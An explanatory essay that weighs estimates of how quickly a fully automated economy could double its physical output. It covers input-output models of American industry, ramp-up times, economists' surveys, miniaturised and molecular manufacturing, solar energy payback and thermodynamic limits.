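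Binder also considers improving management and replacing some machinery with labour. The most productive tenth of plants in a typical industry make at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present-day wage, so factories could save on machinery by using more labour. With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months.

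American industry used such methods in the past. The same calculation with tables going back to 1947 shows that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then, because companies spent decades replacing workers with machinery. An old steel mill might have needed 50 workers where a modern one needs five, but it also needed less equipment per tonne of steel, so it is the better one to copy if robots are cheap.

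Binder found 97 products comparable between 2017 and at least some earlier years. For each, he let the model choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Robots and computers always come from 2017. Combining the best methods with fewer offices, better management and shorter-lived equipment gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year, or a doubling in less than five months. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which gives the range of four to eight months for a doubling.

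This range is much less certain than the one-year figure. Aluminium from 1947 is similar to aluminium today, but machinery has changed a great deal, and Binder can compare old and new machines only by their inflation-adjusted prices. He also did not recalculate the effects of depletion, which could matter because older plants often burned more fuel per tonne produced.

### Two cruder estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, also estimates a doubling time of about a year. It assumes today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

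Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value of factories' yearly output with the value of the factories. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion worth of equipment a year can reproduce its own value in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of output, after subtracting purchased inputs, and $5.4 billion of physical capital. These figures must be in trillions, since one leading chip fab costs at least $10 billion. Binder's total of about $27 trillion for all privately owned equipment and buildings in American industry also fits this correction. The mistake does not affect the result, because only the ratio matters. Both of their formulas for the doubling time are also printed upside down, but the calculations are the right way up.

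Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years, assuming output stays constant while the new equipment accumulates. If new equipment started work immediately, the doubling time would be about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots and construction time. They add that skilled AI control could make everything two to four times as fast, and conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

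Their second method starts from the payback time of a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on the manufacturer using existing factories, and an economy that doubled its robots every few months would have to build new factories quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

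Most of these adjustments are guesses, and Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. At one point they conclude that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years", slower than the estimate from either method. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

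Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems. They credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, which is a simplified version of Binder's calculation. It treats all manufacturing, even food and medicines, as a single industry and leaves out construction, the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

### How far the tables can be trusted

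Input-output tables record dollars, but growth depends on physical goods. This would not matter if every product had a single price, because dollars would then be another unit of measurement. In the economy of machines and energy, suppose we halve the unit of energy. A machine now takes 0.4 units instead of 0.2, and each unit takes 1.5 machines to produce instead of 3. The two numbers still multiply to 0.6, so the growth rate is still 0.91. Errors arise when an industry sells many different things at different prices. A dollar spent on machinery might go toward a simple conveyor or a precision grinder, and a rapidly growing economy may need a different mix from the one companies bought in 2017.

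Imports cause a different problem. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy and assumes that American factories could make everything the country imports, using the methods in US tables. But for some goods, the country does only the less equipment-intensive part of the work. A company that designs chips in California and has them made in Taiwan can report high sales while owning little equipment, which makes chips look easier to produce than they are. Ireland is an extreme case because multinational companies record profits there from factories elsewhere. Its calculated growth rate is an implausible 1.14 a year, so Binder excluded it. Tables for the whole world would solve this problem only if they also recorded equipment in enough detail.

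Even 398 industries are too few to reveal every bottleneck. The equipment data cover only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each smaller industry the average for its group. In the model, a chip fab therefore has the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry. The 2017 tables also have no separate industry for humanoid robots, so Binder combines the inputs of the machinery, electronics, car and electrical industries and assumes that a robot factory needs the same equipment as a car factory. Strain wave reducers and other precision parts are not modeled separately, so a bottleneck in them would not show up.

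If the averages only understate the resources needed to make a scarce part, the error is probably small. Suppose a part accounts for 1% of all equipment but takes ten times as many resources as the tables imply. The economy would need 9% more equipment for the same output, and the growth rate would fall from 0.79 a year to about 0.72. Growth would slow much more if no amount of spending could speed up the supply of a part. The equations cannot represent this limit, because in them any industry can expand at the common rate if it receives enough inputs. The dispute over advanced chips is about whether the production of lithography machines can expand in this way.

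The result depends most on the assumption that AI and robots can do every job in production. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's calculations do not include a probability of full automation, and he says that predictions of slow growth may be right if it never happens.

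*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that the remaining human tasks would be weak links, holding back growth even after machines had taken over most of the work. Binder replies that the people whose jobs disappear could do these tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before industry ran out of workers. That would take just over four years at one doubling a year, and he expects AI to automate the remaining tasks by then. His reply works if the displaced workers can learn the jobs quickly and live where the work is. If the remaining tasks require rare skills, such as repairing lithography machines, a shortage of workers could begin with the first doubling.

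## How long would the build-up from today's economy take?

Binder calculates that if machines could do every job in production tomorrow, electricity generation would still take about four years to double and about two more to double again. He treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's physical size because producing anything requires it.

The delay arises because today's economy serves consumers, and its machinery, metal and construction industries are far too small to support growth at the maximum rate. Shops, hospitals and film studios can do little to help build a machine-tool factory. Machine-tool makers need machine tools, so the few existing makers would first have to supply one another. Energy is also hard to expand, because it is already a large industry, which leaves less slack to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their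 output.

### A simple estimate

Suppose investors set up a group of fully automated factories that use everything they make to build more factories. The old economy produces Y a year and sends a share s of it to this autonomous sector. If the sector has capital K (its machines and buildings) and can grow by itself at a rate g, its capital changes at the rate

dK/dt = gK + sY.

Starting from nothing, after t years the sector has

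K = (sY / g)(e<sup>gt</sup> − 1).

Total output has doubled when the autonomous sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing one unit a year takes k units of capital, this happens when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g.

Suppose g is 0.6 a year and k is 3. The United States spends about 13% of its output on new buildings, equipment and housing, which is a rough upper limit for s because most of the rest is consumer goods and services. Total output doubles in 4.5 years if s is 13%, and in 12.5 years if s is 0.1%. Binder reports about five years and about twelve for the same shares.

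The size of the initial effort, s, matters little. Halving it delays the result by about one doubling time of the autonomous sector, or 14 months here. The growth rate, g, matters more, since halving it with s at 13% lengthens the wait from 4.5 years to 6.9.

A value of 3 for k is roughly right for the present economy, which includes a lot of housing. But a sector that adds 60% to its capital each year must produce at least 0.6 units per unit of capital, so its k can be no more than 1.67. Using 1.67 would shorten the two estimates to 3.6 and 11.5 years. Other simplifications make the formula's estimates too short. It treats all output as interchangeable, although home builders can't immediately supply a machine shop. If investors diverted the whole 13%, the old economy could not replace its worn-out equipment, and its output would fall.

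### An industry-by-industry estimate

Binder modelled the build-up for 71 American industries to deal with the mismatch between them. In the model, a planner continuously decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. Binder assumes that consumption and foreign trade stay the same, and that industry keeps its 2017 production methods, except that robots and AI replace the workers from the first day.

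The planner tries to end up with as much capital as possible, in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. The exact goal makes little difference if the period is long enough. Even a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible would do best to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to shoes near the end, much as a driver on a long journey detours to a motorway. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

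The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach two, four and eight times its present level if new equipment starts work immediately.

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as it is now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, equipment used as it is now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

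Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and the planner prioritizes them. Energy is the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth. By its third doubling, which takes 1.1 years at emergency use, the economy is close to its maximum growth rate.

The estimate of 2.4 years for the first doubling assumes that consumption is frozen, which pushes investment above 60% of output by the second year and close to 90% by the fourth. By comparison, the United States spent roughly 40% of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War. The next table gives the years to the first doubling of energy output, at emergency use, when investment is capped and the planner has to wait for new equipment.

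| Most that the economy can invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder expects an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years and thinks it most plausible that the first doubling takes four to five years. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. But Americans now invest closer to 20%, and at that rate the first doubling would take almost six years even without a lag.

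The planner could also tear down existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts, but this would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that a factory needs.

At emergency use, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early part of this path roughly matches Denain and Rivière's forecast for robot production in 2030. In the model, robots are easier to supply than energy and raw materials. But the model, like the more detailed tables, would not reveal a shortage of precision gears or lithography machines.

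Binder points out two other errors. The first doubling could be slower, because investors may need time to respond and builders may need time to learn automated construction. It could also be faster, because industry will probably have already shifted towards making robots and data centres by the time AI can do every job.

### When AI directs human workers

Binder's calculation starts when machines can do all the work. Before then, people would have to help build the first capable robots, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a fairly gradual start. Binder thinks investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before.

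Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, think AI could greatly increase what these workers produce. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them and advise them as they worked. It would also redesign whole factories using the recordings, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone on them. This stage needs no advances in robotics, so it could begin before robots are ready.

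Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and reach this figure by multiplying three gains:

- Better instructions double what the average worker produces. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better planning triples what the average firm produces. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

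Multiplying the three gains gives twelve, which they round down to ten. The first two gains start from measurements, but it is a guess that AI could bring every worker and firm up to the level of the best. The third is entirely a guess. The first two also overlap, because some firms do well by employing better workers.

Two more cautious assumptions together reduce the tenfold gain to about threefold. First, Binder's more modest assumption about better management implies a gain of about 17% instead of 200%. Second, if the number of workers and their productivity both double but the workers have to share the same machines, output rises 2.5-fold rather than fourfold in a standard model where workers receive two-thirds of income.

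Making human workers more productive would speed up the build-up. If the old economy produced three times as much and investors diverted 13% of it, the simple formula implies that the autonomous sector would match today's output in 2.9 years instead of 4.5. But retraining people and reorganising factories would also take time, and this kind of growth ends once people are working as efficiently as they can. After that, further growth would have to come from robots.

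### Who would buy the output, and who would pay for the factories?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought growth should be limited by how fast consumer demand grows, and asked "who is buying a car every other day?" Another replied that automated factories can keep growing even without consumer demand, for example if their owners are in an arms race or want to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first reader objected that these are special cases and not a normal extension of today's economy.

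People would want enough ordinary goods to absorb the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But people might not be able to afford the goods. One reader pointed out that robots could push down wages while the investment boom pushed up prices and interest rates. In that case, sales to consumers would depend on governments or the owners of the machines sharing the gains.

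Lower wages would also affect the money available for investment, because some of it comes from workers' savings. According to Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, automation could pay for itself only if the money saved out of income from machines and AI covered all the investment that further automation needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 40 goes to the owners of machines and AI and 60 to workers. Owners save half their income and workers save a tenth, so owners save 20 and workers save 6. If automation needs 24 a year, it depends partly on workers' savings. If the owners' income rises to 50, they save 25 and can fund it alone. Edhan and Hellman show that such a shift in income can make automation self-financing even if it lowers total output slightly, because owners save a larger share of their income than workers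 do.

Reaching that point may depend on investors being too optimistic. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) also describes an economy in which high-saving owners sustain a large stock of capital. In its model, an economy with little AI capital gets there only if a period of inflated prices leads companies to build more than they otherwise would. The capital can remain after prices fall. Binder's planner doesn't need inflated prices, because the planner decides how much to invest.

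### Tasks left for people

Binder's reply to the weak-links argument was that output could still grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people. Jones and Tonetti calculate much smaller gains. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at work that makes up a share a of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − a))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>,

where σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Perfectly automating the third of the economy that they attribute to cognitive labour then raises output by less than a fifth. Perfectly automating 95% of the economy raises it only 3.6-fold.

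The gap between 3.6 and 20 comes mostly from the formula's assumption that nothing else changes, so people who lose their jobs don't do more of the remaining work. If everyone moved to the last 5% of tasks, 20 times as many people would be doing them, and output would rise another 20-fold, to about 72 times its original level. Binder's 20-fold gain corresponds to a σ of zero, where no task can make up for any other. In practice, the gain depends on whether workers can switch to the remaining tasks, for example whether a former accountant can learn to rewire an old building, which Jones and Tonetti give as an example of work that people may keep for decades.

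Jones and Tonetti's forecasts allow workers to change tasks, but growth is still slow because machines take over the remaining tasks gradually. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Binder's calculation starts from full automation, so both could be right if reaching that point takes decades.

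Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) give a reason why the last tasks could take especially long to automate. AI learns a job partly from data the job produces, so jobs with little data lag behind. In their model, if the capital stock stays fixed, automation may start quickly but then slows. For example, if the human share of tasks has fallen to 10% after ten years, it might take another ten to reach 5%. If capital can grow, their model also ends in explosive growth.

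Physical work may be the last to be automated. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that seeing and handling objects takes far more computing than reasoning does. He gives an example in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. But he assumes that the world's AI chips do as many calculations in a year as, according to his source, they do in a second. Correcting this alone cuts the 92 years to about six, although his example covers only about half a million workers.

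### Slow adoption and regulation

Companies often take decades to make full use of a new technology, as they did with electricity. Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than most inventions, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled people than installing unfamiliar machines. This is a good reply to the claim that rapid growth will never happen, but it does not shorten the build-up. A five-year delay in adoption would by itself make the wait for the first doubling twice as long.

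Governments could also refuse to allow automated factories. Binder thinks they would struggle to keep refusing, because factories would move to places that allowed them and those places would soon be much richer. If the United States banned automated factories and China did not, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from importing or developing the robots.

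This argument is strongest for a country that can make everything it needs. A small country that welcomed robot factories would still have to buy advanced chips, and only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them. Governments that control these supplies could slow the build-up in other countries, at least until someone found a substitute.

### Why economists forecast a few per cent

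Most economists expect nothing like an industrial explosion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s.

The survey also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI would have to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The median economist expected growth in that scenario of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7%. The median AI specialist expected 5.3% in the late 2040s. At 3.5% a year, output doubles in 20 years.

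In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. The survey only partly supports this. Its scenario covers most tasks but not all, so the remaining tasks could still limit growth. But the economists were already assuming very capable robots, and they gave economic reasons for expecting modest growth. The most common was slow adoption, and others included an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

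The forecasts also measure different things. Economists predicted GDP, which counts goods and services by their value. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because machines would become extremely cheap if other machines made them. The number of factories could therefore grow faster than GDP, though this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 3.5% a year and a doubling every year or two.

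Binder's model assumes a planner who makes no mistakes and finds the fastest path that the available equipment allows. It is good evidence that a build-up within several years is physically possible, given full automation and no bottlenecks too small to appear in the tables. Grilo is right that it provides little evidence about how likely such a build-up is. That also depends on whether AI learns all the necessary jobs, companies adopt it quickly, governments allow it and investors pay for it. If, for illustration, each of these had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%. They are probably not independent, since a government in an arms race might both permit the factories and pay for them. The economists in the survey gave the scenario with very capable AI by 2030 an average probability of 14%.

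## How fast could replication become with better technology?

Binder's estimate of four to eight months per doubling relies only on production methods that industry uses or has used. New technology could make machines cheaper to build, much smaller, or more like living cells. Growth would still depend on the energy supply, and the planet's limits would eventually constrain it.

### Learning from production

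Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. An experience curve relates a product's cost to its cumulative output, the total number of units ever made. If the cost halves after every d doublings of cumulative output, then

C = C<sub>0</sub> × (Q / Q<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−1/d</sup>,

where C<sub>0</sub> and Q<sub>0</sub> are the cost and cumulative output at the start. If d is 3, each doubling lowers the cost by about 21%, close to the 20% that Todd assumes for robots.

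Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, use these curves to argue that an industrial explosion would accelerate. If equipment takes half as many resources to make, the same factories can make twice as much of it, so the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and d is 3, the second takes 79% of a year, the third 63%, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than five years in total, so growth would soon hit some physical limit.

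Davidson and Hadshar take most of their figures for d from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

| Sector | Doublings of output that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

Davidson and Hadshar expect d to be between 1 and 5 for robots and the equipment that makes them. In the example above, the limit of five years would fall to two years if d were 1 and rise to almost eight if d were 5. They do not trust the figure for robots, which comes from the investment company ARK Invest. ARK Invest did not provide its raw data.

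A product can also become cheaper without becoming faster to replicate, as happened when American companies replaced workers with machinery. Companies with cheap robots would try to use less machinery rather than fewer workers. Past experience curves do not show how quickly they would succeed, or how much of the improvement came from research that needed time as well as production.

### Smaller machines

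A small machine can finish its work sooner than a large one of the same design. Suppose a tool moves at speed v and has to travel a distance L to cut a part, which takes time L/v. If the machine and the part are both N times smaller in each dimension, the tool travels only L/N at the same speed, so the cut takes L/(Nv). The part weighs N<sup>3</sup> times less, but so does the machine, so the machine can produce its own weight in parts in 1/N of the time.

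The tool can still reach speed v because smaller parts can withstand greater acceleration. Shrinking a part by a factor of N divides its mass by N<sup>3</sup>, but divides its cross-section, which determines how much force it can bear, by only N<sup>2</sup>. Its maximum acceleration is therefore N times higher, which matches the rule in the University of Basel's *What can we learn from scaling*. This is just enough to reach v in 1/N of the distance.

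In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman used N = 5 for his Autofac, the one-metre workshop. He estimated that a full-size robotic machine shop would weigh 6,250 kilograms and copy itself in 25 weeks, while a 50-kilogram Autofac would take five weeks. After one year, a single Autofac would have become about 1,000, weighing 50 tonnes in total, and a single machine shop would have become four, weighing 25 tonnes. After two years, the Autofacs would weigh 50,000 tonnes and the machine shops 100 tonnes. The owner would let the machines multiply at the small size and have them build larger ones only at the end.

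Furnaces do not follow this rule. A furnace N times smaller holds N<sup>3</sup> times less heat but has only N<sup>2</sup> times less surface to lose it through, so it cools N times faster. Feynman therefore plans to share one large steelworks among thousands of Autofacs. Chemical reactions, such as resin curing, are another exception because they take as long in a small vat as in a large one.

Electric motors become too weak as machines shrink. If a motor is made N times smaller and its wires carry the same current per square millimetre, its magnetic force falls by a factor of N<sup>4</sup>, according to Union College's *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems*. A motor five times smaller would produce 1/625 of the force, but the machine would need 1/25. Thin wires cool easily and can carry more current for their size, which helps, but Feynman still expects motors to take up a larger share of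 a small machine.

The physicist Richard Feynman, Carl's father, took miniaturisation much further in a 1959 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote. An operator with remote-controlled tools would build a machine shop a quarter of the normal size, use it to build another a quarter of that size, and so on. After six steps, the tools would be about 4,000 times smaller than normal, and a billion tiny lathes would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. The operator would have to improve accuracy at every step, because loose joints and uneven screws would otherwise ruin the next set of tools. Very small parts also stick together because their molecules attract each other.

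Nobody has completed such a series. In 1994, the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car 4.8 millimetres long, but people had to assemble its 24 parts with a micromanipulator, and it cost more than a full-size luxury car. A tenth of a microgram of lubricant in the wheel bearings made the car seize up because the lubricant was too thick for such small parts.

Smaller organisms also reproduce faster, but the effect is weaker than for machines. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species and nine artificial replicators and found that replication time is roughly proportional to the fourth root of mass. For machines of one design, it should be proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass. A replicator 10,000 times lighter would copy itself 10 times faster on the biological trend and about 22 times faster on the mechanical one. Several of the artificial replicators, including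 NASA's lunar factory, have never been built, so the comparison is much better evidence about organisms than about machines.

### How quickly can a power system pay back its energy?

Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel generates 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on these panels cannot grow faster than 10% a day, even if all their energy goes into making more panels. If it grows continuously at that rate, it doubles in about seven days.

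In the fourth part of his series, Binder reports that today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. When he uses American input-output tables to include the factories and equipment behind them, he gets a payback time of 1.6 years for the solar power industry. The payback time is about a month for machine tools and three weeks for steel, so energy is the slowest part of an economy that runs on solar power.

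Much of the material in today's solar panels is there to make them last 25 years. A fast-growing economy would not need panels to last that long, so Binder designed one to last a year. It is a plastic sheet weighing 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. The sheet contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. Iron-air batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron, then release it at night by letting the iron rust. Aluminium cables would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

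Building this system would take 0.90 megajoules for every watt it supplies on average. A watt is one joule per second, so the energy payback time is 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. Without storage or long-distance cables, the payback time would be less than two days.

These figures leave out the energy needed to build the smelters, cable works and other plants that make the parts. In a slowly growing economy this hardly matters, because each plant produces parts for decades. But if the economy grows at a rate g per day, the average plant is only 1/g days old and has produced much less. Binder estimates that including the plants raises the payback time to 10.4 + 154g days. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so

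g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

This gives a growth rate g of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Construction lags and the time needed to process materials raise the doubling time to 16 days.

The design assumes plenty of robots and very little delay between one factory and the next. Perovskite cells would have to survive outdoors for a year, and a key battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used the AI model Claude to design plants as light as possible. With plants as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be about 32 days. He considered versions with and without storage and long-distance cables, and found that each could still double within about a month with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

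The sixteen-day limit applies only to the power system. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, which Binder did not analyse in this way. In his model of American industry, the economy grows at a rate of 0.48 a year with present-day solar panels, doubling in 17 months. If energy cost nothing and the rest of industry stayed the same, growth would still be only about 1.5 a year, doubling in five and a half months, because industries such as steel and machine tools would then be the bottleneck.

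### What living things show

Organisms are proof that some replicators can double much faster than factories do.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | 10 minutes | Rich nutrients |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 20 minutes | Rich nutrients |
| Fastest algae | About 2 hours | Light, carbon dioxide, water, minerals |
| Fruit flies | Days | Food from other organisms |
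| Rats | About 6 weeks | Food from other organisms |

The bacteria grow fast partly because they have good feedstock. Jun and colleagues explain that *E. coli* can make all its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but grows faster if it gets them ready-made. It stops growing when its nutrients run out. If a single cell weighing 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms could keep doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

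Bacteria may already replicate nearly as fast as their chemistry allows. In *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, Mehta and Kondev (2025) consider a cell in which every protein builds a copy of itself. The proteins in a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, contain about 7,400 links between amino acids, and the fastest known rate of assembly is about 20 links a second, so a copy takes just over six minutes. That figure applies to known cells, but not to every possible replicator. When Mehta and Kondev calculate the limit from basic physics instead, it ranges from ten seconds to thousands of years, depending on how much energy is needed to start each reaction.

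Algae are a closer match for a factory that starts from raw materials, because they build themselves from air, water and minerals. But they do not make steel beams or supply electricity to a distant city. Fruit flies and rats show that replicators with brains can double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial organisms could multiply quickly and then start building complex machines on instructions from AI. No animal does this, and the doubling times in the table do not include the time needed to build the machines.

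### Molecular manufacturing

In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes factories that build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. Such factories could have parts as small as those in living cells, made from materials as strong as those used in industry. Drexler bases his case for their speed on the same size rule. In a 2003 debate that Freitas and Merkle quote, he said that moving parts a million times smaller could work a million times as often, making a factory a million times as productive for its weight.

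To make large products, small machines would pass their output to larger ones. In Freitas and Merkle's example, a one-metre machine joins eight blocks, each half a metre wide. Half-metre machines work twice as fast, so four of them can supply all eight blocks in the time the large machine needs. Sixteen quarter-metre machines can supply the 64 smaller blocks that go into those eight. Each stage takes up half as much space as the next larger one, so even a long series of stages is compact. Drexler's tabletop design has ten stages and weighs about a kilogram, and Freitas and Merkle report that it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

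The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought such machines were impossible. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom around it, which would take more tiny "fingers" than could fit in the space. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where the builder wanted. In the 2003 debate, he added that enzymes do control reactions, but they need water and cannot make materials such as steel.

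Drexler replied that his machines did not need fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right place, and ordinary chemistry would determine how the neighbouring atoms behaved. Ribosomes already build proteins without gripping every atom. He also said his factories would not have to work in water, because machinery would position the molecules.

Recent experiments by the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies support Drexler on this point. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. Each pair began at the top of a tall, three-legged molecule that served as a tool. In a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, the team moved a silicon chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 trillionths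 of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the bond to the tool broke and the carbon stayed on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also arranged nine pairs in an X and added carbon to existing pairs to make chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%, so all four succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, a structure that needed 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts, unless the builder could correct mistakes.

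Sticking is a problem, but better chemistry can reduce it. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled a silicon atom off the surface instead. Cowie and colleagues got better results by covering the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only the sites they needed. To remove silicon on purpose, Blue and colleagues also made a tool that grips its carbon more strongly. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the warmer temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

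None of this is close to a self-replicating factory. Chemists make the tool molecules in advance, and each one delivers only a single pair of carbon atoms. A laboratory microscope does the positioning, and Freitas and Merkle point out that assembly with such large equipment is very slow. The experiments also do not address closure. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo suspects that very fast molecular robots would make only a limited range of products and could not copy themselves.

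A molecular factory would still need energy. Binder thinks that if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, it would take weeks to double, like his thin solar panels. If it could do everything locally, it might get enough energy to double in several days. The one-hour copying time could therefore apply to a few machines with a large outside power supply, but not to a whole economy that has to build its own.

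### Does thermodynamics set a speed limit?

In 2013, the physicist Jeremy England published a formula that many people took to be a universal limit on replicators. A process that almost never runs backwards must produce entropy, a measure of disorder, usually by giving off heat. England applied this to replication and found that

s ≥ ln(g / δ),

where s is the entropy produced per copy in units of Boltzmann's constant, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one turns back into its original ingredients. On the usual reading, a replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart must waste more energy.

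Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that this reading is wrong. Suppose a molecule X turns an ingredient A into another X. The exact reverse requires two X molecules to meet, so doubling the number of X molecules in the same space makes it happen four times as often, and there is no fixed rate δ per replicator. If each X could instead turn back into A by itself at a fixed rate, thermodynamics would require new X molecules to form from A without a parent at least as fast as by copying, so X would not really be a self-replicator.

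In practice, replicators usually break down into waste rather than their original ingredients. This is a separate process, so its rate has no necessary connection to the energy used in copying. Using the death rate of *E. coli* for δ, Kolchinsky finds that a new cell must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, while England estimates that it actually produces 330 billion. Even if the formula applied, doubling the copying speed would raise the minimum by only 0.69 units. The formula therefore sets no useful speed limit for factories, which are limited by the energy needed to make their materials.

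### Land, sunlight and heat

People use energy at a rate of about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Binder calculates that his panels would supply about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms, forests and cities. That is about 330 times present use, or between eight and nine doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in about eight years, and one that doubled every 16 days would reach it in less than five months.

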